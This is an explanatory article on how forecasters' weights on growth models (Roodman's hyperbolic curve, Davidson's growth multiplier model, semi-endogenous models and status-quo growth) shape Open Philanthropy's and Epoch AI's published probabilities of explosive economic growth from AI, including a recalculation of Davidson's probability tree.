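# How subjective model weights affect published probabilities of explosive economic growth

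## What an explosive-growth probability is and where the weights enter

Explosive growth means growth in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of about 3% since 1900. An explosive-growth probability is a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the world economy reaches that pace by some date, usually 2100. No large economy has come close. China, the best-known case of rapid catch-up growth, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. Because explosive growth has never happened, forecasters cannot estimate its probability from past cases. They combine growth models, forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and judgements about obstacles, and must decide how far to trust each. A model weight is the share of belief that a forecaster gives to one of these models or sources.

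Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI have published widely read estimates of the probability of explosive growth. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, released its figures in June 2021. Its researcher Tom Davidson presented them in a long report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), and a plain-language post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). In November 2025, the funder announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that grew out of a group of volunteers who were collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its estimate comes from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which reviews the arguments for and against explosive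 growth.

The two estimates are not independent. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Epoch paper, and Davidson commented on it before publication. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor on Epoch AI's *Funders* page, with a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu no longer work at Epoch AI. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them, they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

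Open Philanthropy wanted the number as a check on another forecast. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a report on transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. She put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson thought these probabilities were high for an extraordinary claim, and asked whether economics gave grounds to dismiss them. Strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out TAI in Cotra's sense this century. He concluded that there were none. The answer also mattered for how much money and attention Open Philanthropy should give to AI risk, since the case for that work is stronger if the effects of AI are large and come soon.

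### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It equals population multiplied by average income, so it can grow because population rises, average income rises, or both. Economists often track output per person instead, which leaves out population growth.

Because growth compounds, doubling times show its effect better than percentages do. At a constant annual rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and a little over two and a half at 30%. Over a decade, 3% growth makes the economy about a third larger, while 30% growth makes it almost fourteen times as large, an increase that would take close to ninety years at 3%. Davidson gives electrification as an example. Factories and households in Britain and the United States switched to electric power between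 about 1880 and 1950, and at ten times the pace the change would have taken seven years.

### Three views of growth to 2100

The hyperbolic trend comes from very long-run data. In the series that Davidson uses, annual GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold rise took far less time than the first. A simple equation with this property is dY/dt = k·Y^c, where Y is output, k is a constant and c is greater than 1. The growth rate is then k·Y^(c−1), which rises as the economy grows. If c is 1.5, the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples. Each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is 2047 in the version fitted by Davidson's colleague David Roodman. Nobody expects output to become infinite. The equation has to fail before then, and people disagree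 about how far growth would rise first. One prominent explanation for the historical pattern is that new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. On this account, the feedback loop ended in rich countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Most papers on very long-run growth, as Davidson acknowledges, instead emphasise a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration but does not rule one out. The data before 1900 are also very uncertain, especially the ancient data.

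Semi-endogenous growth models explain the steadier period since then. In these models, research drives growth, but ideas get harder to find, so a constant number of researchers makes ever slower progress. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, technology settles at a growth rate of γn ÷ (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the workforce, a fixed share of which does research, γ measures how much additional researchers add to the flow of ideas, and φ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. With the values they take from surveys of the evidence (γ = 0.2, φ = 0.8), technology grows exactly as fast as the workforce. The United Nations projects much slower population growth this century, so the model implies that income growth will slow. The implication reverses if AI can do the work of researchers and other workers. Labour can then be accumulated by investing output,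 and for realistic values the old feedback loop returns, with AI systems in place of people.

Status-quo growth, which Davidson calls the standard story, is the expectation that growth to 2100 will stay near or below the rates seen since 1900. The main evidence for it is that output per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years. Davidson's category includes both a marked slowdown and a rise to 4%, and most economic forecasts still fall within it. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about US growth. The median respondent in every group expected 2.5% a year, above the official and private baselines of 2.0% and 1.7% but far below 30%. These medians do not show how much probability respondents gave to extreme outcomes such as explosive growth.

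### The published figures and the events behind them

| Estimate | Date | Figure | Event | What counts as explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, post and main report | June 2021 | "at least 10%" | Advanced AI drives explosive growth this century | GWP growth of 30% a year or more |
| Davidson, appendix to the report | June 2021 | "about 30%" | Explosive growth from any cause, beginning before 2100 | Output per person growing by more than 30% a year for more than ten years |
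| Erdil and Besiroglu | July 2023, revised 2024 | "about even" | Widespread automation, then explosive growth, by the end of the century | One year in which GWP exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level |

Davidson's two figures are compatible, since the first is a floor and the second is a central estimate. He regards only the floor as robust. He writes that his central estimate might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60% on a different day.

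The gap between Davidson's 30% and Epoch AI's even odds is harder to interpret because the two probabilities are for different events. The most important difference is duration. Davidson's appendix requires more than ten years of growth above 30%, which multiplies output per person almost fourteenfold at the least, whereas Epoch AI's definition requires output to rise 30% above its previous peak only once. If automation raised world output tenfold over eight years and growth then fell back to normal, output would have grown by about 33% a year. That would meet Epoch AI's definition in each of the eight years, but it would not meet Davidson's because the growth was too brief. This kind of case is relevant because Erdil and Besiroglu offer a large one-off jump in output as one of their three arguments for explosive growth.

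The choice between total output and output per person makes less difference. If population grew by 1% a year, growth of 30% per person would mean total growth of 31.3%. Epoch AI's comparison with the previous peak excludes recoveries from disaster. If output fell from 100 to 50 and then rose to 70, the economy would have grown by 40% in the year of the rebound but would still be producing less than before the fall. The deadlines also differ slightly. A run of fast growth that began in 2098 would satisfy Davidson's condition even if most of it fell in the next century.

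Almost any future that meets the test in Davidson's appendix would also meet Epoch AI's threshold for growth, but the reverse does not hold. The same forecaster should therefore give the Epoch threshold at least as high a probability. This may explain some of the difference between a 30% probability and even odds, but neither publication contains an estimate for the other's event, so there is no way to tell how much. Erdil and Besiroglu describe their definition as consistent with Davidson's, which is fair for the 30% growth threshold in his main text but not for the ten-year condition in his appendix. They also use a phrase very close to "about even" for a conditional probability, the chance of explosive growth if human-level AI arrives.

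### How a weight changes a probability

The simplest way to combine several models is a weighted average:

P = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Each p is the probability of explosive growth according to one model, each w is the weight on that model, and the weights add up to 1. Take two models with invented figures, one giving 80% and the other 10%. Equal weights produce 45%. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the second model to the first raises the result to 52%, a change of seven percentage points. In general:

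change in P = weight moved × (p₁ − p₂)

The gap between the models' probabilities matters as much as the weight. If the second model had given 70%, the same shift would have moved the result by only one point, from 75% to 76%, and the choice of which model to trust would hardly have mattered. With three or more models, the effect also depends on which one loses the weight. Taking a tenth of the total weight from a model that gives 10% has a very different effect from taking it from one that gives 70%.

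When a forecast multiplies probabilities, by contrast, the effect of changing one depends on all the others. Davidson explains his floor of 10% as the product of two judgements: a probability above 30% that human-level AI arrives in time, and a probability above one third that explosive growth follows if it does. The second is a conditional probability, so multiplying them does not require the two to be independent. The figures that follow are recalculations that Open Philanthropy did not publish, and they treat the floors as exact values for illustration. Doubling the first probability to 60% raises the product from 10% to 20%. If the second probability were two thirds, the same doubling would raise the product from 20% to 40%. The product also cannot exceed any of the probabilities multiplied, so if the second is one third, the product is at most one third even if AI is certain to arrive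 in time.

A forecaster can also use weights within a step, in which case both rules apply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster estimates the probability of human-level AI by averaging two forecasts, 80% and 20%. Moving a tenth of the weight to the higher forecast raises that step's probability by six points. The final probability rises by only two points if the chance that explosive growth follows is one third, and by four if it is two thirds. Later steps therefore reduce the effect of an earlier weight, most of all for a forecaster who gives those steps a low probability.

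Neither Open Philanthropy nor Epoch AI published a single weighted average over the hyperbolic trend, semi-endogenous models and status-quo growth. Based on the raw data alone, Davidson would put some weight on both the explosive and the standard story, with more on the standard story for the near future, but he doesn't quantify these weights. He assigns numerical weights separately to forecasts of when AI will arrive, theories of what drives growth, and possible growth outcomes if AI does not arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu rate each objection on a likelihood scale and then reach an overall judgement, without a formula that links the ratings to that judgement.

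Averaging the three views would require a single probability of explosive growth from the semi-endogenous model, which can't be calculated until someone specifies the chance of advanced AI. Giving that model more weight shifts the forecast towards slower growth in a world without AI that can replace workers, and towards explosive growth in a world with it.

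## What each growth model predicts when taken alone

The models give very different probabilities of explosive growth before 2100. A hyperbolic curve fitted to twelve thousand years of output implies that it is almost certain, while the methods behind most economic forecasts imply that it is almost impossible. A modified version of the curve, which starts from the growth rate of recent decades, gives a probability close to 50%.

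### Roodman's hyperbolic model

David Roodman published his model in June 2020 in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), and a post for general readers, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The core is the hyperbolic equation given earlier, with 1 + B in place of c and an extra term for depreciation:

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y

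Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, s·Y^B + δ. The term s combines the share of output that people reinvest with the return on that investment, and δ, which is negative, covers wear and loss. Growth is constant if B is zero, hyperbolic if B is above zero, and slowing if B is below zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The fitted δ is so small that it matters only for ancient economies, so each doubling of GWP now multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

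Roodman gives an example of why B might be positive. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three inputs double, output doubles, as though someone had built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, because every factory can use the same idea at once. People now have four units of output to invest instead of one, so if each input gains four units in the next generation, it rises from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. The acceleration depends on investment increasing every input, including labour and technology. In textbook growth models, the workforce and technology grow at rates set outside the model, which prevents this acceleration.

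Roodman then uses stochastic calculus to add random shocks, which push output slightly up or down at every instant. Nothing pulls output back to its earlier path, so if a plague or a lucky invention changes GWP in 1800, all later growth starts from the new level. Small early differences therefore have large effects later. In one of Roodman's twenty sample histories, all starting in 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE.

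The data on gross world product run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first figure, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. The last is $73.6 trillion. Roodman chose the parameter values that make this series most likely, then simulated 10,000 histories from the starting point. The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

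Starting from the 2019 level of output, Roodman's fitted model gives 2047 as the median date for output to reach infinity, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman describes an explosion by the end of the century as "all but inevitable" in the mathematical world of the model, but he does not treat this as his own forecast. He thinks the infinity suggests that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy depletes, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

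In the model, growth passes 30% before output reaches infinity. Davidson used the model to estimate the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034–2065. An appendix to his report gives almost the same dates, with a median of 2044 and a range of 2033–2063.

Roodman's dates are so early in large part because the fitted equation implies an immediate jump in growth to about twice its actual rate. A short calculation, which neither author published, shows the effect. Without shocks or depreciation, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate). At the 2019 level of output, the equation implies growth of about 7.1% a year, so output would become infinite in 26 years, in about 2045. Actual growth over the previous two decades was about 3.5% a year. Starting from that rate, it would take 52 years, until about 2071.

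### Davidson's growth multiplier model

Davidson built a second model to correct two features of Roodman's. Roodman treats shocks at neighbouring times as unrelated, so several decades of disappointing growth have no bearing on the next decade, and growth returns at once to the long-run curve. He also gives ancient observations less weight only because they are uncertain, although they may also be less relevant to a modern economy. The growth multiplier model keeps the idea that growth changes with the size of the economy, but takes the latest growth rate as its starting point. It works in four steps:

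1. Divide the history of GWP into periods, each ending when output has grown by a chosen factor, r.
2. Divide the average growth rate of each period by that of the period before. These ratios are the growth multipliers.
3. Draw one multiplier at random, with lower odds for older ones, and multiply the current growth rate by it to get the next period's rate, g.
4. Calculate how long output takes to grow by the factor r at the new rate, which is ln r ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Add the drawn multiplier to the list and repeat.

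Suppose r is 2, growth is 3% in 2025, and the list of past multipliers is 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which Davidson made up to explain the method. A first draw of 2 raises growth to 6%, and output doubles by about 2037. A draw of 1.5 then raises growth to 9%, and output doubles again by 2045. Two more draws of 2 raise growth to 18% in 2045 and 36% in 2049, which is explosive.

If the first draw is 0.5, growth falls to 1.5% and output does not double until about 2072. Even if the next draw is 1.5, growth rises to only 2.25% and output does not double again until after 2100. A low draw delays doubling by far more than a high draw speeds it up, so the model's predicted dates have a very long tail.

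In the real data, growth has risen by about 40% on average with each doubling of GWP. Davidson prefers an r of 1.6 and a discount rate of 0.9, so an observation loses a tenth of its weight each time GWP halves going back in time. With these settings, the two models give the following dates.

| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
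| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | Never |

The early dates are almost the same, but the medians are fifty years apart. The growth multiplier model also gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. That figure comes from the last step of the procedure, which adds each drawn multiplier to the list. A run of slow periods therefore makes further slow periods more likely, and some simulated economies never recover. Davidson defends the rule by arguing that a forecaster who had really seen five slow periods would expect a sixth. Without the rule, the 15% falls to zero and the 70% date moves from 2200 to 2147, while the median moves by only three years.

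Most of the gap between the medians arises because the growth multiplier model starts at the actual growth rate. Even without a discount on old data, its median is 2084. The table below shows the further effect of the discount. The delays are Davidson's, and the weights are recalculated from his formula, scaled so that an observation from 2000 counts as 100%.

| Discount rate | Weight of 1940 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay to median, r = 1.6 | Delay to median, r = 2 |
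|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 23% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 46 years | 19 years |
| 0.75 | 42% | 18% | 2% | 89 years | 29 years |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 0.7% | 190 years | 34 years |

Davidson's published weights for the two lowest rates are smaller than these. They match the weights his formula gives for rates of 0.7 and 0.6, so one set of labels in his table is probably wrong. The error would not affect his preferred setting. He regards rates of 0.8 or lower as unreasonable because they let the last fifty years dominate a forecast that runs much further ahead.

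The choice of r has no strong justification, but it greatly changes the effect of the discount. A rate of 0.7 delays the median by 34 years if r is 2 and by 190 years if r is 1.6. Davidson attributes this to shorter periods picking up the slowdown of the 2010s, which a steep discount then magnifies. Even at his preferred rate of 0.9, the median is 2075 if r is 2, 2093 if r is 1.6 and 2108 if r is 1.3, so the choice of r determines whether the model gives better or worse than even odds of explosive growth by 2100.

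Davidson does not take the precise dates seriously. He thinks his model overcorrects, because one slow period lowers growth in every later period, and that the best forecast would show some return to the long-run trend. If he had to rely on past output data alone, he would still put more weight on his model than on Roodman's.

### Whether history supports the curve

Both models assume that growth rates tended to rise with the size of the economy over thousands of years. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) found very little evidence for this. Most estimates of output before modern times are extremely unreliable. An influential 1993 paper by Michael Kremer used population figures going back a million years to argue that growth had accelerated. Garfinkel traced its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also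 examined archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before, and judged the best-grounded ones to be at least weak evidence against a smooth acceleration.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the predicted dates. Growth was certainly far lower in the distant past than it is now, and any model of this type fitted to data showing this will extrapolate a rise. When Roodman moved all his observations to the top or bottom of their uncertainty ranges, the median date changed by less than five years. The errors do more to weaken the case for trusting the curve at all. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case there was no long acceleration to extrapolate.

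Leaving out old observations altogether has a much larger effect. Davidson refitted both models to shorter stretches of history and found these median dates for explosive growth.

| Data used | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to the present | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE to the present | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 to the present | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 to the present | 2098 | 2089 |
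| 1600 to the present | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 to the present | 2213 | 2302 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1600 only | 2951 | 2166 |

Roodman's date of 2043 depends heavily on data from before 1000. The growth multiplier model depends little on those data, since its median stays between 2082 and 2093 for every starting date up to 1300. Davidson warns that Roodman's equation is a poor fit for data series that start in 1300 or later, and that small technical changes could move the dates it predicts from those series by decades.

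The table is also relevant to a second objection, that growth jumped once or twice and never followed a smooth curve. Neither model predicts explosive growth by 2100 from only the data before 1600 or only the data after 1800. The forecasts of explosive growth this century depend on the rise in growth between those dates, around the industrial revolution, which does not establish a trend if it was a single transition.

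Roodman's own test supports the objection. He fitted his model to the data up to each date and checked where the next observation fell in the forecast. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly and independently across the percentiles. Three very high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern.

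In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are over. But he objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rose in proportion to output, which corresponds to a B of 1. Any B above zero makes growth accelerate and output reach infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. Evidence against proportionality therefore may not rule out a smaller positive B. He also argued that comparisons between models mean little unless each model specifies how large and how independent its errors should be.

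Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that three separate growth rates for three eras require more adjustable numbers than one curve, so a good fit is less impressive. He added that steady growth within each era is a terrible fit to the data since 1500, which are the most reliable available. He conceded that the population estimate for 1 CE could be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would make it impossible to infer whether growth accelerated before 1500. Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*.

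Kremer's 1993 paper also offers evidence that does not depend on estimates of ancient output. He compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. A perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120. However, five cases are very few, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

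Explosive growth remains possible even if growth jumped in steps. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a model of this kind in 2000, treating two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves. Each curve is a growth mode with its own constant doubling time, and a faster mode takes over once it has become large enough. The modes correspond to the spread of toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson used the speed-ups between past modes to suggest that output in the next one would double in days or weeks, which is far beyond explosive growth. He considered very large changes likely within a century.

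Hanson's projection relies on only a few transitions, so it is weak evidence about when another will come or how large it will be. Garfinkel prefers an alternative in which growth in each earlier era was probably irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. That view gives no basis for predicting when the next transition will come.

The poor fit since 1900 is harder to dismiss, because modern data are much better. World output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of Roodman's forecasts from earlier data. That is low but not extraordinary, and catch-up growth in poorer countries has raised the total. Roodman also fitted the model to income per person in France, as a stand-in for the richest economies, and every observation after 1870 fell below the median forecast.

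Davidson estimates that growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for about 120 years, during which output rose ten- to fifteenfold. If a B of 0.55 applied to those economies alone, a tenfold rise in output would have multiplied their growth rate by about 3.5. Neither Davidson nor Roodman makes this calculation, and Roodman designed his model for the whole world, but the calculation still shows how far the leading economies have departed from the model's curve. Earlier slowdowns ended, but output grew much less during them. It rose by a factor of only 1.7 during the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE.

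Davidson thinks the curve fits recent data poorly because falling birth rates ended the old feedback loop in rich countries. If he is right, those data are not evidence against the loop itself, but the curve is unreliable until something else, such as AI, can expand the workforce in the same way.

An earlier forecast shows the danger of ignoring such a change. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to two thousand years of population data. They projected, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

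The equation also fails when fitted to data from the past million years, giving a 98% chance that humanity's economy eventually collapses. Roodman and Davidson reply that people could not share ideas efficiently before language, so the mechanism should not apply that far back. This is a plausible reason to start the data in 10,000 BCE, but it implies that the equation holds only under certain conditions.

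### Semi-endogenous models and status-quo growth

Semi-endogenous models can explain why growth stayed steady for so long after the feedback loop ended. Over the past eighty years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person in the leading economies has risen at a roughly constant rate. Because ideas get harder to find, the growing research effort has only kept progress steady.

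Under the parameter values given earlier, technology grows exactly as fast as the workforce in the long run. Roodman reports that even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. If the workforce followed the same path, the long-run pace of technological progress would fall by almost a third. If population stopped growing, progress would eventually slow towards zero. Countries could postpone this by moving a larger share of their workers into research, but that share cannot rise for ever. Without AI that can replace workers, these models predict growth far below 30%.

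AI that can replace workers would remove this limit, because research effort would no longer depend on births. Ideas would still get harder to find, but Davidson finds that for realistic values the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to outweigh this. The models do not predict when such AI will arrive.

Status-quo methods give explosive growth a probability close to zero. Most of the long-range projections Davidson reviewed assume technology in the leading economies will keep advancing at about its recent rate, which rules out explosive growth. The expert survey he uses to represent this view implies a probability far below 1%.

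### Mixing an accelerating curve with ordinary growth

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in a mixture of two models. The figures below are illustrative recalculations that neither Open Philanthropy nor Epoch AI published. They are based on a probability of explosive growth by 2100 of zero under status-quo growth, 100% under Roodman's model, and 51% under the growth multiplier model. The 51% is a linear interpolation between that model's probabilities of 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200.

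| Weight on the accelerating model | Remaining weight on status-quo growth | Result with the growth multiplier model | Result with Roodman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 50% |

Each ten points of weight on Roodman's model add ten points to the probability of explosive growth, compared with about five for Davidson's growth multiplier model. To reach 30%, Davidson's central estimate, a forecaster would need to put 30% of the weight on Roodman's model or 59% on Davidson's. Someone who accepts that growth accelerates as the economy gets larger must therefore still decide whether growth will soon return to its old curve or continue from its recent level, and that choice can halve the probability.

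The probabilities also depend on the deadline. The growth multiplier model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, and Roodman's gives about 18%, interpolating between his published dates. With a weight of 50% on either model, the mixture gives 5% or 9% respectively. A forecaster interested only in the next decade would therefore gain little from working out which model is better.

Averaging output forecasts would work much less well than averaging probabilities. Roodman points out that his model gives future output an infinite expected value, because some of its paths reach infinity. Even a tiny weight on the model therefore makes the expected output of the whole mixture infinite. By contrast, a 1% weight on it can add at most one percentage point to the probability of explosive growth.

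Fixed weights also ignore whether AI that substitutes very well for human workers will arrive, which Davidson considers decisive. If it does, he is inclined to trust a projection somewhere between his own model's and Roodman's, and otherwise he trusts the status-quo projections. The weight on acceleration then becomes the probability that such AI arrives. If AI that can raise growth is three decades away, Davidson would also delay his model's median by another thirty years, to about 2110 even with no discount on old data.

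## How Open Philanthropy's figure of about 30% was calculated

Open Philanthropy's central estimate comes from an appendix in which Davidson sets out a probability tree, a branching diagram of questions. Each answer leads to another question or to an outcome, and has a probability that assumes the earlier answers on its path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Adding the probabilities of all the paths to an outcome gives the probability of that outcome.

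Only four inputs affect the probability of explosive growth.

| Symbol | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | AI that can do any remote job as well as a top human worker arrives by 2080 | 45% |
| t | Such AI, if it arrives, tends to drive explosive growth | 80% |
| b | No unforeseen bottleneck stops it | 75% |
| u | Explosive growth happens even though such AI does not arrive in time | 2% |

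The calculation is:

P = a × t × b + (1 − a) × u

P = 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.27 + 0.011 = 0.281

Davidson rounded his outcomes to one significant figure or to the nearest 5%, and published this result as about 30%. The unrounded 28.1% is a recalculation that Open Philanthropy did not publish, as is every result below that uses changed inputs. Of the 28 percentage points, 27 come from paths on which the AI arrives.

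### Whether the AI arrives in time

To work out the probabilities, Davidson imagines AI robots that can each replace one human worker at a lower cost. The scenario is extreme but concrete, and it is easy to model because the robots substitute perfectly for people in both production and research. He doubts that explosive growth would require such complete substitution. After reviewing the models, he concludes that AI would have to greatly speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use.

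That condition is too vague to forecast, so Davidson replaces it with a simpler milestone, the virtual worker. This is one or more AI systems that can together do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He calls this choice "extremely rough-and-ready" and accepts that a virtual worker might not be enough, or that something less capable might be.

Virtual workers have no bodies, so a building site would still need robots. He thinks virtual workers would probably develop the necessary robotics quickly, but he does not argue for this in the report, and the tree has no branch for it. Giving that step a 90% chance would in effect lower the first input from 45% to about 40%, and the result from 28% to 25%.

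The deadline is 2080 because growth would need time to build up. Machines that could do every job would be few at first, and investors would have to build enough of them to add substantially to the human workforce. In the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30%. He believes the real delay would be years, which makes the deadline strict. A virtual worker that arrived in 2090 would miss it, even though he would expect explosive growth to follow within years. The 45% is a weighted average of three forecasts of AI progress.

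### What follows if it arrives

Davidson puts the chance that AI robots would drive explosive growth at 80%, assuming no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. He bases this mainly on theories in which new ideas are the source of growth. Most of the other 20% represents the possibility that no existing theory describes an economy in which machines can replace all workers. He allows a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, a question on which he did very little research. The probability of explosive growth, given AI robots, is therefore 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%.

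Davidson writes that if he had estimated the conditional probability directly, he would have chosen something closer to 75%, which would have raised the final result to 35%. To reach 75% by changing only one factor, he would have to raise the chance of avoiding a bottleneck from 75% to about 94%, or raise the probability of a tendency towards explosive growth from 80% to 100%. He may be overlooking doubts in his direct estimate that he notices only when he considers the steps separately, or he may be allowing too much doubt at each step. He says that the 60% may be too low, but keeps it.

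A bottleneck could still leave growth well above today's rate. Davidson gives an 80% chance that it would take effect only after growth in output per person had passed 5% a year. China has exceeded that rate every year since 1980, and going from today's 2% to 5% is a much smaller step than going from 5% to 30%. The remaining 20% allows for a bottleneck that is already slowing the leading economies. He calls this split somewhat arbitrary.

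Virtual workers might also arrive without tending to cause explosive growth. For this case, he first uses the same odds as for a world without impressive AI, about 65% for a slowdown and 35% for steady growth. He then settles on 50% each, because very capable AI might help sustain growth even if it could not make it explosive.

### What follows if it does not

Davidson gives explosive growth a 2% chance if virtual workers do not arrive in time. Growth has risen before for reasons that people at the time could hardly have imagined. For example, an economist in 1600 would probably not have foreseen the industrial revolution. Davidson also mentions brain emulation, which would run human minds on computers and so let investment increase the number of minds, and radical biotechnology that makes people more capable.

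The probability is low because he favours theories in which growth accelerated only while the population, or the number of researchers, was growing faster and faster. He considers it his least stable input and thinks values of 5–10% could be reasonable. Using 10% would raise the final result by just over four percentage points.

If explosive growth does not happen, growth either slows or continues at about its present rate. Davidson starts from the 75% weight he puts on semi-endogenous theories, which predict a slowdown as population growth falls. He subtracts ten points because AI less capable than a virtual worker might still speed up growth, which leaves 65% for a slowdown and 35% for steady growth. In this part of the tree, the weight on semi-endogenous theories does not affect the probability of explosive growth. Cutting the 65% chance of a slowdown by 25 points would move about 13 points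 of the final forecast from slow growth to steady growth.

### The four outcomes

The paths end in four outcomes, which Davidson defines by the annual growth of world output per person:

- **Explosive growth:** more than 30% a year for more than ten years, beginning before 2100.
- **Significant increase:** no explosive growth, but more than 5% a year for more than twenty years, beginning before 2100.
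- **Exponential growth:** neither of these, with average growth between 1.5% and 5%, around its recent range.
- **Sub-exponential growth:** no significant increase, and average growth below 1.5%.

The next table multiplies out every path.

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives, tends to cause explosive growth, no bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
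| Same tendency, bottleneck above 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 | 7.2% | Significant increase |
| Same tendency, bottleneck below 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.20 | 1.8% | Half exponential, half sub-exponential |
| AI arrives, no such tendency | 0.45 × 0.20 | 9.0% | Half exponential, half sub-exponential |
| No such AI, explosive growth anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No such AI, steady growth | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Exponential |
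| No such AI, growth slows | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Sub-exponential |

The equal split of the 1.8% path is an assumption made for this recalculation, but assigning all of it to one outcome would change the totals by less than a percentage point. The totals for each outcome are close to the published figures.

| Outcome | Recalculated | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 28.1% | about 30% |
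| Significant increase | 7.2% | about 8% |
| Exponential growth | 24.3% | about 25% |
| Sub-exponential growth | 40.4% | about 40% |

The published figures add up to 103%, which Davidson attributes to rounding. Rounding does not explain why 7.2% became 8%, though the discrepancy is too small to matter. If the first input were 50% instead of 45%, all four outcomes would round to the published figures, so one of the figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

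Slow growth is therefore the most likely outcome, about 12 percentage points ahead of explosive growth. In the plain-language post, Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so (about 1.4% growth a year).

The earlier example of a tenfold rise in eight years, too brief to count as explosive growth here, would also be too brief to count as a significant increase. If output per person then grew by 2% a year for the next 72 years, average growth over the eighty years would be about 4.8%, so the whole period would fall within the range for exponential growth despite the tenfold rise at its start.

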